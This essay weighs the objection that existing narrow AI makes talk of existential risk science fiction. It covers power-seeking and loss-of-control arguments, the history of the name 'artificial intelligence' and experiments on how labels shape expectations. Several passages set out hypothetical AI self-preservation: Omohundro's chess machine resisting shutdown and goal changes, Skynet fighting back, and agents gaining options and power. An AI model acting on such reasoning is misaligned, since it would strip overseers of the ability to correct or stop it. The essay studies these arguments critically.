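# Do narrow AI systems make existential risk irrelevant? The objection that talk of "AI" is science fiction

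## What the objection says and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people need intelligence for, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or playing chess. Some people in the field believe that future AI systems could end human life. In May 2023 many of its best-known figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others in the field think the whole discussion is a mistake. They reply that the AI that companies build and sell is a collection of programs that each do one bounded job, and that the public worries about the wrong thing because it associates "AI" with the machines in films.

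The sceptical view is common among specialists, though not dominant. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning, in which programs learn from examples, whether they agreed with nine statements. 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 43% agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth think the risks are overstated but still warrant concern. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough.

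Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the teaching company Coursera, is a prominent proponent of this view. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and Ng told Bloomberg TV that such fears were "much more science fiction than science". NDTV reported the remark in *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, and also reported his concession that AI does bring risks, including cybersecurity risks. Three academics at Radboud University in the Netherlands, Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, Marvin van Bekkum and Djoerd Hiemstra, make nearly the whole case in a short article for Radboud Recharge. They write that search engines, spam filters and speech recognition are "specific AI", meaning that each is good at one task. They say general AI does not exist and, if it ever comes, will take a very long time. They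 argue that fear of it distracts from lost privacy, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, the electricity that data centres use and the growing power of large technology companies.

### Three programs and some definitions

A spam filter, a chess program and a coding agent differ in what they can do outside their tasks. The spam filter receives a message and returns a label. At worst, it lets junk through or hides a real message. The chess program receives a position and returns a legal move. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, receives an instruction in ordinary language, writes program code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. Its commands can do anything the user's account permits, including deleting files, installing software and contacting other machines. Even when its task is as narrow as a game of chess, the agent can take actions outside that task.

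*Narrow AI* means a system that is built for one bounded kind of task and can do only that, such as the chess program. A *general-purpose model* is a single trained model that can do many unrelated kinds of task. The familiar example is the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text. The border between the two is not always clear, and a general-purpose model can look narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by over 100 independent experts, lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related jobs like finding where small molecules bind.

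*Applied AI* is AI used in a product or service, and a narrow product may run on a general-purpose model. The same report distinguishes the model GPT-5 from ChatGPT, the system around it, and notes that one company can build a customer-service chatbot on another company's general-purpose system. The Radboud researchers acknowledge that a single language model can serve translation software, spam filters and search engines. So the spam filter may be a small statistical program that can do nothing else, or a large language model inside a system that outputs only the label.

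*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed meaning. Field's survey uses the term only for systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The Radboud authors mean a system that, like a human, can perform a variety of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI, which is already on sale, in very similar terms, so the Radboud authors' "general AI" already exists if their definition is read literally. They would deny this, and they add that humans can learn new things while AI systems cannot, which is presumably how they would distinguish general AI from current systems.

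An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophe can kill many people without being existential. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that both sides of the debate blur these terms. They limit their own discussion to extinction because the public debate is mostly about extinction.

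*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A coding agent that kept running for an hour after a stop command would be a concern under the European definition but would fall well short of the first.

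### The argument in five steps

Set out in order, the objection runs:

1. The AI systems in use are narrow.
2. The arguments for existential risk concern general systems that act on their own.
3. So those arguments do not describe anything that exists.
4. The word "AI" makes people picture film machines all the same.
5. So talk of existential risk directs attention to the wrong place.

Step 1, with the usual addition that the systems will stay narrow, is the *narrowness premise*. If it and step 2 are true, step 3 follows. Step 4, the *naming claim*, is about the public and is separate from the engineering claims. The L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) links today's fears to the Terminator films and quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on misleading human metaphors, such as "thinking" and "understanding", that the field has used since its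 beginning. Its founders chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames the industry itself for the story of destruction. But a real danger can resemble a frightening film, so the resemblance is not evidence for or against the danger.

Step 5 also needs the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to *present harms*, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Marcus (2026) goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, claiming that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse.

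### The argument on the other side

The argument that the objection opposes also begins with chess. Omohundro (2008) warned that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care, and Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarized the reason. A machine whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, because it would then play none. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play, and to resist being given another goal, which would make it play less chess. The machine needs no malice to have these reasons, and almost any other simple goal would provide them too. Philosophers use the term *instrumental convergence* to mean that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps. If the designers specified the goal badly and then tried to correct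 it, a capable machine would therefore have a reason to stop them.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a reply from the Utrecht University research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, is the best technical defence of the narrowness premise among these sources. A chess program searches a space that its designers defined, the legal moves of chess, and its goal has meaning only inside that space. Extra computing power makes it search the space better, but it will never disable an off switch, because that is not a chess move. The reply concedes that if designers widen the space to include actions in the world, they should expect the tactics that Omohundro describes. Its example is a military drone that learns chess and kills its opponent. The reply seems right about the chess program, but a coding agent can act in the world, so it falls under the concession.

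Some mathematics shows how both sides can be right. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. The agent's goals are a function $u$ that gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. From any point $t$ in the tree the agent can reach a set $L(t)$ of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and the worth of being at $t$ is the best expected value in that set:

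$$u(t)=\max_{l\in L(t)}u(l)$$

If $L(t_1)$ contains everything in $L(t_2)$ and more, then $u(t_1)\geq u(t_2)$ for every possible $u$, because enlarging a set cannot lower its maximum. The agent therefore loses nothing by moving to the point with more options, whatever its goal. The options in a chess program's tree are squares and pieces, while those in a coding agent's tree can include passwords, copies of files and rented computers.

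The result has limits, because when $t_1$ and $t_2$ each offer something the other doesn't, their ranking depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no general notion of power can rank every pair. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that agents seek power by default, but thinks it is only modestly useful for predicting what they will do, except when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

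Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further. He notes that money would help him reach many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank, because he has other values too. To get from "power is useful" to human extinction, one must show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, whatever the harm to people, and he finds that the leading arguments do not show this. As an illustration, he told GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the trials. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the picture of a literal-minded machine, though an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent does in the middle of a long task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that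 the narrower argument about off switches needs substantial extra assumptions. None of this criticism relies on AI being narrow. It concerns what capable agents would do if they existed, so changes in AI products weaken it less than they weaken step 1.

### What the steps leave unstated

People who make the objection don't usually say that narrow systems cannot cause a catastrophe, but step 3 is reassuring only if they cannot. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction in the literature: an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests, or people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for instance in making biological weapons. On the second route, the software need not be general or have goals, because a person supplies the general intelligence and the goals. Step 2 describes only the first route. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* dismisses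 the Hollywood version but still names "incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives" as the systems that should worry people most.

The objection also assumes that narrow systems will stay narrow. Thorstad summarises a well-known opposing argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which begins with the claims that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. A list of present products does not refute either claim. Tarsney says the incentive is that a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace paid labour. He adds that a language model alone is not much of an agent, but it becomes part of one when developers connect it to software that executes its plans and feeds back the results. So even if an engineer is correct that the model "only predicts text", the product built with it may do more.

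At a conference in New Delhi in 2026, Ng said that when someone dents a wall with a hammer, nobody blames the hammer (NDTV Profit, *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*, 2026). The comparison fits a spam filter but fits a coding agent badly, because the user of a hammer chooses every blow, while the user of an agent leaves most of the steps to the software. Ng also compared AI to aviation, where engineers cannot control aircraft perfectly but have made them safer by finding and fixing faults. This is a better comparison, but it makes a different argument, in which control is incomplete and safety depends on repairs keeping up.

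Step 5 assumes that attention is fixed, so that an hour spent on extinction is an hour taken from bias or privacy. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because regulation aimed at current harms may also lower existential risk, and because California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may help people now and do nothing about extinction. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so a sceptic may want firmer evidence. Researchers have run experiments on whether attention trades off in this way.

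### Three conclusions that people run together

The modest conclusion is that the risk is absent now. Steps 1 to 3 would support it for one route to catastrophe if the systems in use really were narrow. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, makes a much stronger claim when he gives doomsday "a 0% chance" (reported in Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). A survey of existing software cannot show that future software will pose no risk.

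Concluding that the risk is not worth discussing requires a probability and some idea of the stakes. According to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. With eight billion people alive, that comes to about 800 expected deaths, and anyone who accepts the figure and does not count future generations can reasonably spend their time on something else. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within a decade, at least a million times Ng's figure. Michael Vermeer of the research institute Rand, whom the L.A. Times column quotes, calls such extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they rest on assumptions that nobody can test. He is probably right, but Ng's figure rests on untestable assumptions too. A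 risk can also be unlikely and still worth discussing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and gives that finding as a reason to keep monitoring.

Some critics advise building only narrow systems. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that Swoboda and colleagues cite, imagines a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer and answers, "don't build one". This may be excellent advice, but it is inconsistent with the claim that the danger is too fanciful to talk about. The only reason not to build a general system that acts on its own is that it might be dangerous, and someone would have to work out which systems the advice rules out.

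## The name “artificial intelligence”, chosen in 1955

Step 4 of the objection, the naming claim, is that the word "AI" leads the public to picture machines from films. The name dates from the summer of 1955, when four American researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They were John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men. They based the whole study on a conjecture, something they believed but had not proved, that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate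 it.

"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" lists seven topics: how to program computers to do more, language, networks of artificial neurons, the efficiency of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and creativity. The founders suspected that creativity was ordinary thinking plus some guided randomness, and they wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer. So they wanted a general machine from the start, and their list included self-improving machines, which sceptics now dismiss as science fiction.

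### Why McCarthy chose it

In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), which he wrote without checking any documents, McCarthy recalled that he and Shannon had been collecting papers on related subjects for a book. Shannon wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence, so they called it *Automata Studies*. Many of the papers seemed pedestrian to McCarthy, and for the summer study he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase "artificial intelligence" before, but nobody has found an earlier use.

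McCarthy (1988) gave a second reason in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to avoid association with cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's field, which studied how animals and machines use feedback to steer towards a goal. Its emphasis on analog feedback seemed misguided to him, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener "as a guru" nor to have to argue with him. He added that the Dartmouth group cared about human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks, so on his account the name was never meant to suggest an artificial person.

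The name was also less boastful than some of the earlier talk about computers. The historian Thomas Haigh's *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Edmund Berkeley's popular 1949 book *Giant Brains*. Berkeley held that any machine that handled information and controlled the order of its own operations was already thinking, and he told readers how to build one with two light bulbs and some switches. The Dartmouth group reserved the word "intelligence" for things that were hard to program, such as learning and using language, which Haigh calls a retreat. Other names were available. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had the most advanced program of the time, went on calling their work "complex information processing" for some years, and a British symposium in 1958 chose "Mechanization of Thought Processes".

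The summer project achieved little. The foundation paid $7,500 of the $15,000 requested, the guests came for short and different periods, and McCarthy recalled "no real joint work". The only results from actual programs came from Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, whose program proved theorems in logic, and from Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play checkers. But McCarthy thought the name had helped. When he and Minsky proposed an artificial intelligence laboratory in 1958, people were enthusiastic rather than puzzled.

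The linguist Emily Bender takes a harsher view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) calls the name a marketing term from its first use, meant to hold together unrelated problems and appeal to a funder. She also objects to the word "conjecture", which she says let the proposers proceed as if intelligence were computable without defending the idea or defining its terms. McCarthy's memoir supports part of this. He chose the name for its effect, but also because he thought a field's name should state its long-term goal.

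### Wishful mnemonics

The best-known complaint about such names came from inside the field, in a short, rude paper that the computer scientist Drew McDermott published in 1976 about his colleagues' habits. Programmers use mnemonics, names that remind them what a piece of a program is for, but the computer ignores what the names mean. Suppose a researcher writes a program that is supposed to understand stories, and names its main loop, the part that runs over and over, UNDERSTAND. He has assumed what he ought to show, and he is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, and then seeing whether the researcher can persuade anyone that G0034 does any part of understanding. *wishful mnemonics* (levon003, 2023) takes McDermott's passage from Melanie Mitchell.

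The essay *Truly Part of You* retells McDermott's second example. Some programs of the time stored knowledge as a network of labelled points, and one might record that HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program now records that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". The program still runs exactly as before, because only the reader had drawn any meaning from the old label.

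Critics now apply McDermott's complaint to the name of the whole field, but he was less severe than that suggests. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he also defended the field's willingness to explore weird ideas as the only way to make progress, and he ended by saying that people in other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

### Other names for the work, and a new name for the ambition

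The name became a liability in Britain. The mathematician James Lighthill submitted a critical report on British AI research in 1972 (Agar 2020, *What is science for?*), and it came out the following year. In a televised debate, McCarthy asked Lighthill why AI researchers should give up after 20 years when physicists had failed to master turbulence in 100. Lighthill answered that the physicists should give up on turbulence. An online introduction to the *Lighthill Report* describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. When the next large British effort began in 1982, its organisers called the subject "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems".

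Haigh describes "expert systems" and "knowledge based systems" as alternatives to the "tainted brand" of AI. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank warned the business community that enthusiasm for AI was again out of control and that disappointment would follow. Wikipedia's *AI winter* traces the term, which means a period of reduced funding and interest, to the meeting where they spoke. Bender notes that during these winters people kept working on translation, speech and vision, often without mentioning AI. In the 2010s many engineers still preferred to say "machine learning" or "deep learning".

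Some successes also stopped being counted as AI. Programs on a phone can now beat chess grandmasters, and Haigh remarks that we responded by agreeing that chess does not need intelligence. When the label became fashionable again, companies attached it to almost any software that learns from data. People who still wanted the general machine proposed in 1955 therefore needed another term. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), McCarthy spoke of "Human Level Artificial Intelligence". Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, and the term spread in the 2000s after the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg took it up.

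The ambition to build general AI came first, and the narrow products inherited its name. It therefore seems odd to treat AGI as a fantasy that enthusiasts added to a sober engineering field, as critics sometimes do. This history doesn't make the ambition achievable, and Milton Mueller has argued that the concept of AGI is itself a myth.

### Proposals to drop the word

Eric Siegel, who runs conferences on machine learning and used to teach the graduate AI course at Columbia University, wanted to get rid of the term. In a 2019 comic monologue, he called AI "a big fat lie" and recommended "machine learning" instead. His first reason was that nobody can define intelligence for engineering purposes. Some definitions are circular, and others keep changing. If AI means getting computers to do hard things, each thing stops counting as AI once a computer does it.

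His second argument was that machine learning works almost only where people have supplied many labelled examples. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011 after learning from 25,000 old questions with their answers. No one has a set of labelled data for "talking like a person", so Siegel concluded that there was no known route to a computer with general fluency. The argument was reasonable in 2019 but failed within a few years. Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of ordinary text, which already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. Siegel's mistake about data undermines his forecast but doesn't affect his complaint about definitions.

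Michael I. Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a milder complaint in 2021. In a report that Slashdot reposted as *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*, he said people had come to believe that "some kind of intelligent thought in computers" was behind the progress and was competing with humans. "We don't have that," he said, though he accepted that the systems had human-level skill at low-level pattern recognition. His larger point was that imitating a person is only one aim an engineer might have, and that a search engine, which makes human knowledge easier to use without imitating anybody, may be a better model for the field. The word "intelligence" makes that choice of aims harder to see. His assessment of the systems' abilities applied to those of 2021.

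Bender's article is the most thorough of the three. She does not explicitly ask people to stop using the word, but she argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that discussions without a working definition risk incoherence. Her examples include programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, match faces and write text. She argues that selling all these under one name suggests that a single thing does them all and therefore learns as flexibly as a person. It also lets a company that sells a face-matching system, for example, benefit from the impression that a fluent chatbot makes. Even a simple program can make a strong impression. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, which turned users' statements back into questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

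She also proposes a mechanism for the naming claim. Stories about thinking machines, such as Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, shaped how the public imagined such machines before the field existed. When a scientist speaks earnestly of artificial intelligence, the audience fills in the details from fiction.

Bender's claim that the systems on her list are "all purpose-built", even where they share components, is a weaker step in her case. It is true of a chess engine and a face matcher but hard to maintain for translation and text generation, since one language model does both. The idea that one thing does many jobs, which she describes as an illusion, has therefore become partly accurate.

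In *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (Technology and Society, 2026), the consultant Colin Ashruf proposes replacing the name with "adaptive statistical pattern engine" or, for those who want to keep the initials, "alternative intelligence". He thinks calling a thing intelligent implies it is more than a tool, but "alternative intelligence" keeps the disputed noun. Siegel's "machine learning" has a similar defect, because "learning" is as much a human word as "understanding", and Ashruf himself prefers to say that engineers "calibrate" a program rather than "train" it.

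### The case for keeping it

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, had been avoiding "AI" in his headlines because he feared that readers would imagine Data from *Star Trek*. In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (Willison, 2024), he announced that he would start using the term. He argued that people need a shared word to discuss the technology's risks and uses, and that they already understand this one. "Large language model" is more accurate, but most readers don't know what it means, so he had to explain it in every article. He suggested telling people that ChatGPT is "not AGI" when they seem to be thinking of science fiction.

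Willison admitted that chatbots look at first like the computers of science fiction, and that this does harm when people trust them with decisions that affect others' lives, but he doubted that refusing to say "AI" would help. Two days later, after some angry replies, he apologised for his tone. In *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, Willison (2024) accepted that many arguments against the term are good and called his own use of it a personal decision. One such argument is from the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who thinks marketers like the label because the public misunderstands it. The blog post *Thoughts on “It’s OK to call it Artificial Intelligence”* adds that meanings change, so an academic definition from 1955 does not determine what people expect today.

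Willison seems right that the word is here to stay, but his substitute is less convenient than he hoped. ChatGPT arguably meets the Radboud paper's definition of AGI, so the reassurance works only if the speaker also explains what AGI means.

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report by 25 researchers on the future of the field. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote its chapter on perception and reality. Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* quotes his main comparison, which he took from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*. If "vehicle" were the only English noun for bicycles, lorries, container ships and nuclear submarines, almost any statement about vehicles would be true of only a few of them. Brooks thinks hype about AI spreads when someone makes a true statement about one system and listeners apply it to the rest. He adds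 that most people are encountering AI for the first time in the current wave and have no way to check what they hear.

His comparison is also a problem for the sceptic's slogan "AI is narrow", which is as broad as a claim about all vehicles. A spam filter that can only sort mail is narrow, but that doesn't show whether a coding agent is.

### From the name to the machine

The critics may be right that the name is vague and boastful, but examples in Haigh's history suggest that it is a poor guide to what the systems can do. In 1968 a California team programming a robot called Shakey published A*, a method for finding the shortest route, and its three inventors became prominent figures in AI. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier published a closely related method for the same job, with no connection to AI. Later programs for proving theorems were far more capable than Newell and Simon's, but their makers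 did not call them AI. In these cases the label depended on who did the work and where.

Other sciences also have poorly chosen names. Dahlgren, in *AI is not AI is not AI*, points out that atoms are divisible, although the word comes from the Greek for "indivisible". Physicists discovered this by experiment and could not have learned it from the word's etymology. John von Neumann, who described the basic design of the modern computer in 1945, borrowed the word "memory" from biology for the part that stores data. Haigh says the term was as jarring then as talk of artificial brains, and nobody minds it now.

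McDermott's test gives the same result for a whole product. If we rename a coding agent G0034, anyone who admired it only because of the word "intelligence" should admire it less. But it can still write code, run it and delete files, because those abilities never depended on the name. The test removes any praise or fear that rests only on the name, and leaves the question of what the system does. Critics can fairly say that a company has given no evidence of an ability if it offers only the label, but it doesn't follow that the ability is missing. A critic of the label can also think the systems are dangerous. Another article in Communications of the ACM calls "artificial intelligence" a buzzword that nobody can define, and also warns that AI methods can produce systems that are "untrustworthy and sometimes dangerous".

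The name may still matter for what the public believes, and researchers have measured how labels change people's expectations.

### From the film to the risk

Most people who worry about AI risk dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*, in which a military computer called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, thinks they should accept it, because they worry about the same two things that happen in the film. People may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Skynet doesn't hate people, though advocates often object to the comparison because real AI wouldn't. It fights back because its operators panic and try to pull the plug. Omohundro used the same reasoning to explain why the chess machine would resist being switched off.

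The essay admits that time travel is silly, that a much more intelligent opponent would not allow the fairly even fight shown in the film, and that some researchers expect a gradual loss of influence over many systems instead of one sudden revolt. But skluug considers it dishonest and bad tactics to deny the resemblance just because the film sounds crazy. An audience that hears "it's nothing like *Terminator*" and then a description of machines killing everyone will suspect that the speaker is hiding something.

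All this shows that the resemblance is real. Whether it counts for or against the risk is a separate matter, and a little probability makes it clearer. Let $R$ be the claim that the risk is real and $F$ the fact that popular films depict it. Bayes' rule gives the odds on $R$ once we take the films into account:

$$\frac{P(R\mid F)}{P(\neg R\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid R)}{P(F\mid \neg R)}\times\frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)}$$

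The first fraction on the right compares how likely such films would be if the risk were real and if it were not. Screenwriters choose a plot because it is exciting, and they chose this one decades before anyone had a system that could do much. They would probably have written it in either case, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 99 should still be at about 1 to 99. Siegel says that a television series about robots is no evidence that such robots will exist. It is also no evidence that they won't. The same reasoning counts against skluug's closing claim that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might, since people also write stories about vampires, which don't exist.

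A more careful sceptic can say that the films affect our judgement, whatever they imply about real AI. Psychologists have long known that people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it, and films make an attack by armed robots easy to picture. The media scholar and artist Dejan Grba makes a related argument in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He writes that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but no valid forecasts, because its makers shape it as popular drama. He adds that it has inspired generations of engineers and can make some ideas attractive to them whether or not the ideas are sound.

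This is a good reason to give less weight to the fact that many people are afraid, and perhaps to the hunches of researchers who grew up on the same films. It is not a reason to discount an argument that someone can state and check without mentioning a film. The films may also make some people less likely to believe in the risk. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom skluug quotes, thinks they have damaged work on AI risk, because people remember the robots and the time traveller and conclude that the subject is ridiculous.

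The philosopher Toby Ord, also quoted in skluug's essay, recalls that a comet struck Jupiter, that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then drew wide attention, and that political support for asteroid preparedness arrived at about the same time. The films were sensational, and they didn't change the danger. But astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, so they can correct a public that is too frightened or too relaxed. Nobody can yet measure the danger from AI in this way, so films have more room to influence what people believe about it.

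## Experiments on what people expect when a system is called AI

Researchers can test whether a name misleads people by describing the same thing to different people under different names and comparing their answers. If they assign the names at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large for chance must come from the name. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments. The researchers worried that wording might be affecting results in their own field. One earlier study had found that people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring, and another that people preferred an "AI technology" to a human for a similar task. Both systems assessed applicants, so the different terms might explain part of the disagreement.

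### Ten names and no description

In the first experiment, 397 people, mostly British, each saw one of ten terms that researchers use for systems that make or support decisions, including "computer", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". Participants learned nothing about what the system did or how it worked. For example, one person rated the statement that artificial intelligence has intentions, and another rated the statement that a computer program has intentions, both on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

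Two of the six rated properties bear directly on the naming claim. *Anthropomorphism*, the tendency to see a thing as human-like, was the average rating of eight statements, such as that the system has a mind of its own, free will, desires or emotions. *Controllability* was the average rating of two statements about whether people can control the system. The team also wrote a third controllability statement, that the system acts independently, which is the closest of the three to how films portray machines. They dropped it because it made the scale less reliable, and report that keeping it would not have substantially changed their interpretation.

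To compare the terms, Langer and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each property:

$$y_i=\beta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{9}\beta_k T_{ik}+\gamma A_i+\varepsilon_i$$

$y_i$ is person $i$'s rating, $T_{ik}$ is 1 if that person saw term $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $A_i$ is how much the person likes dealing with technology, compared with the average participant. "Artificial intelligence" has no $T$ because it is the baseline. So $\beta_0$ is the expected rating of "artificial intelligence" by someone with an average liking for technology, and each $\beta_k$ is how many points higher or lower the expected rating is for term $k$. $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that makes people's ratings differ.

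The baseline score for anthropomorphism was 2.405. "Machine learning" scored 0.300 lower and "computer program" scored 0.654 lower. The baseline score for controllability was 3.510. "Computer program" scored 0.411 higher, while "machine learning" scored 0.142 lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The averages without any adjustment for liking technology are almost identical. The table lists them from most to least human-like, together with a third property, *competence*, which covers statements about great potential, flexible use and results as good as an expert's.

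| Term | Human-like | Controllable | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 3.52 | 4.01 |
| Decision support system | 2.33 | 3.37 | 3.45 |
| Machine learning | 2.09 | 3.38 | 3.69 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.69 | 3.74 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.43 | 3.44 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.93 | 3.85 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.64 | 3.71 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 3.91 | 4.10 |
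| Technical system | 1.74 | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| Computer | 1.65 | 4.22 | 4.23 |

The critics of the name are right that it makes a difference. A gap of 0.65 on an average of eight statements is equivalent to people moving one step towards agreement on about five of them. The standard errors imply that people who saw the same term typically differed from their group's average by about 0.6 points. The name moved the average by roughly the same amount, which psychologists would call a large effect.

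Despite the gap, an average of 2.4 is still on the disagreement side of the scale, and the 3.5 for controllability is on the agreement side. Participants who read only the words "artificial intelligence" tended to deny that it has a mind and to accept that people can control it. Their answers give no evidence that they were picturing Skynet.

The result for "robot" is a problem for the claim that films shape these expectations. Most machines in films are robots, so the word should bring them to mind at least as strongly as "artificial intelligence" does. Yet participants rated robots as clearly less human-like and more controllable. They also gave "decision support system", a phrase with little connection to films, almost the same rating for human-likeness as "artificial intelligence". A defender of the naming claim could reply that people know robots as vacuum cleaners and factory arms,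 whereas they associate "artificial intelligence" with no familiar object, which leaves more room for fiction. Participants did say that they had a clearer picture of a robot. That explanation may be right, but then the effect depends on how vague the term is, and people who use a chatbot every day now have a definite object in mind.

The competence ratings count against another common complaint, that the name "artificial intelligence" makes people overestimate what the software can do. "Computer" and "computer program" scored slightly higher than "artificial intelligence", though the differences could be chance. The same participants also rated, on a five-point scale, whether a system would be worse or better than a human at 13 tasks, including predicting the weather, reading X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. None of the nine other terms differed significantly from "artificial intelligence".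 The ratings depended much more on the task. Diagnosing mental illness was rated 1.7 points below identifying faces, while the largest difference between "artificial intelligence" and another term was 0.14. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human hid some of the effect of the terms, since participants may have taken every term to mean simply "not a human". That is possible, though people who worry about machines replacing them make the same comparison.

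### What "machine learning" would change

Siegel and others want engineers to say "machine learning" instead of "AI". On these figures, the change would remove 0.300 points, a little under half of the 0.654-point gap between "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The evidence for even that reduction is modest. The 0.300-point difference is 2.3 times its standard error, while the full gap is five times its standard error. With nine terms to compare on each scale, one result at 2.3 standard errors isn't very surprising by chance.

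Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "machine learning" has no clear effect on how controllable a system sounds. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors) runs from roughly −0.42 to +0.14, so "machine learning" might sound a little more controllable or noticeably less. "Computer program" would work better for someone who wanted the public to think of AI as ordinary software under human control, but the term also covers calculators and word processors, so it is too broad for a law or newspaper article about AI in particular.

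Inie et al. (2024) discuss the argument that personified language in general, not just the name "AI", makes AI systems seem more powerful than they are and obscures their harmful effects. A company that renamed its product a statistical model but still said that it thinks and understands would leave most of the problem McDermott complained of in place.

### A factory and a call centre

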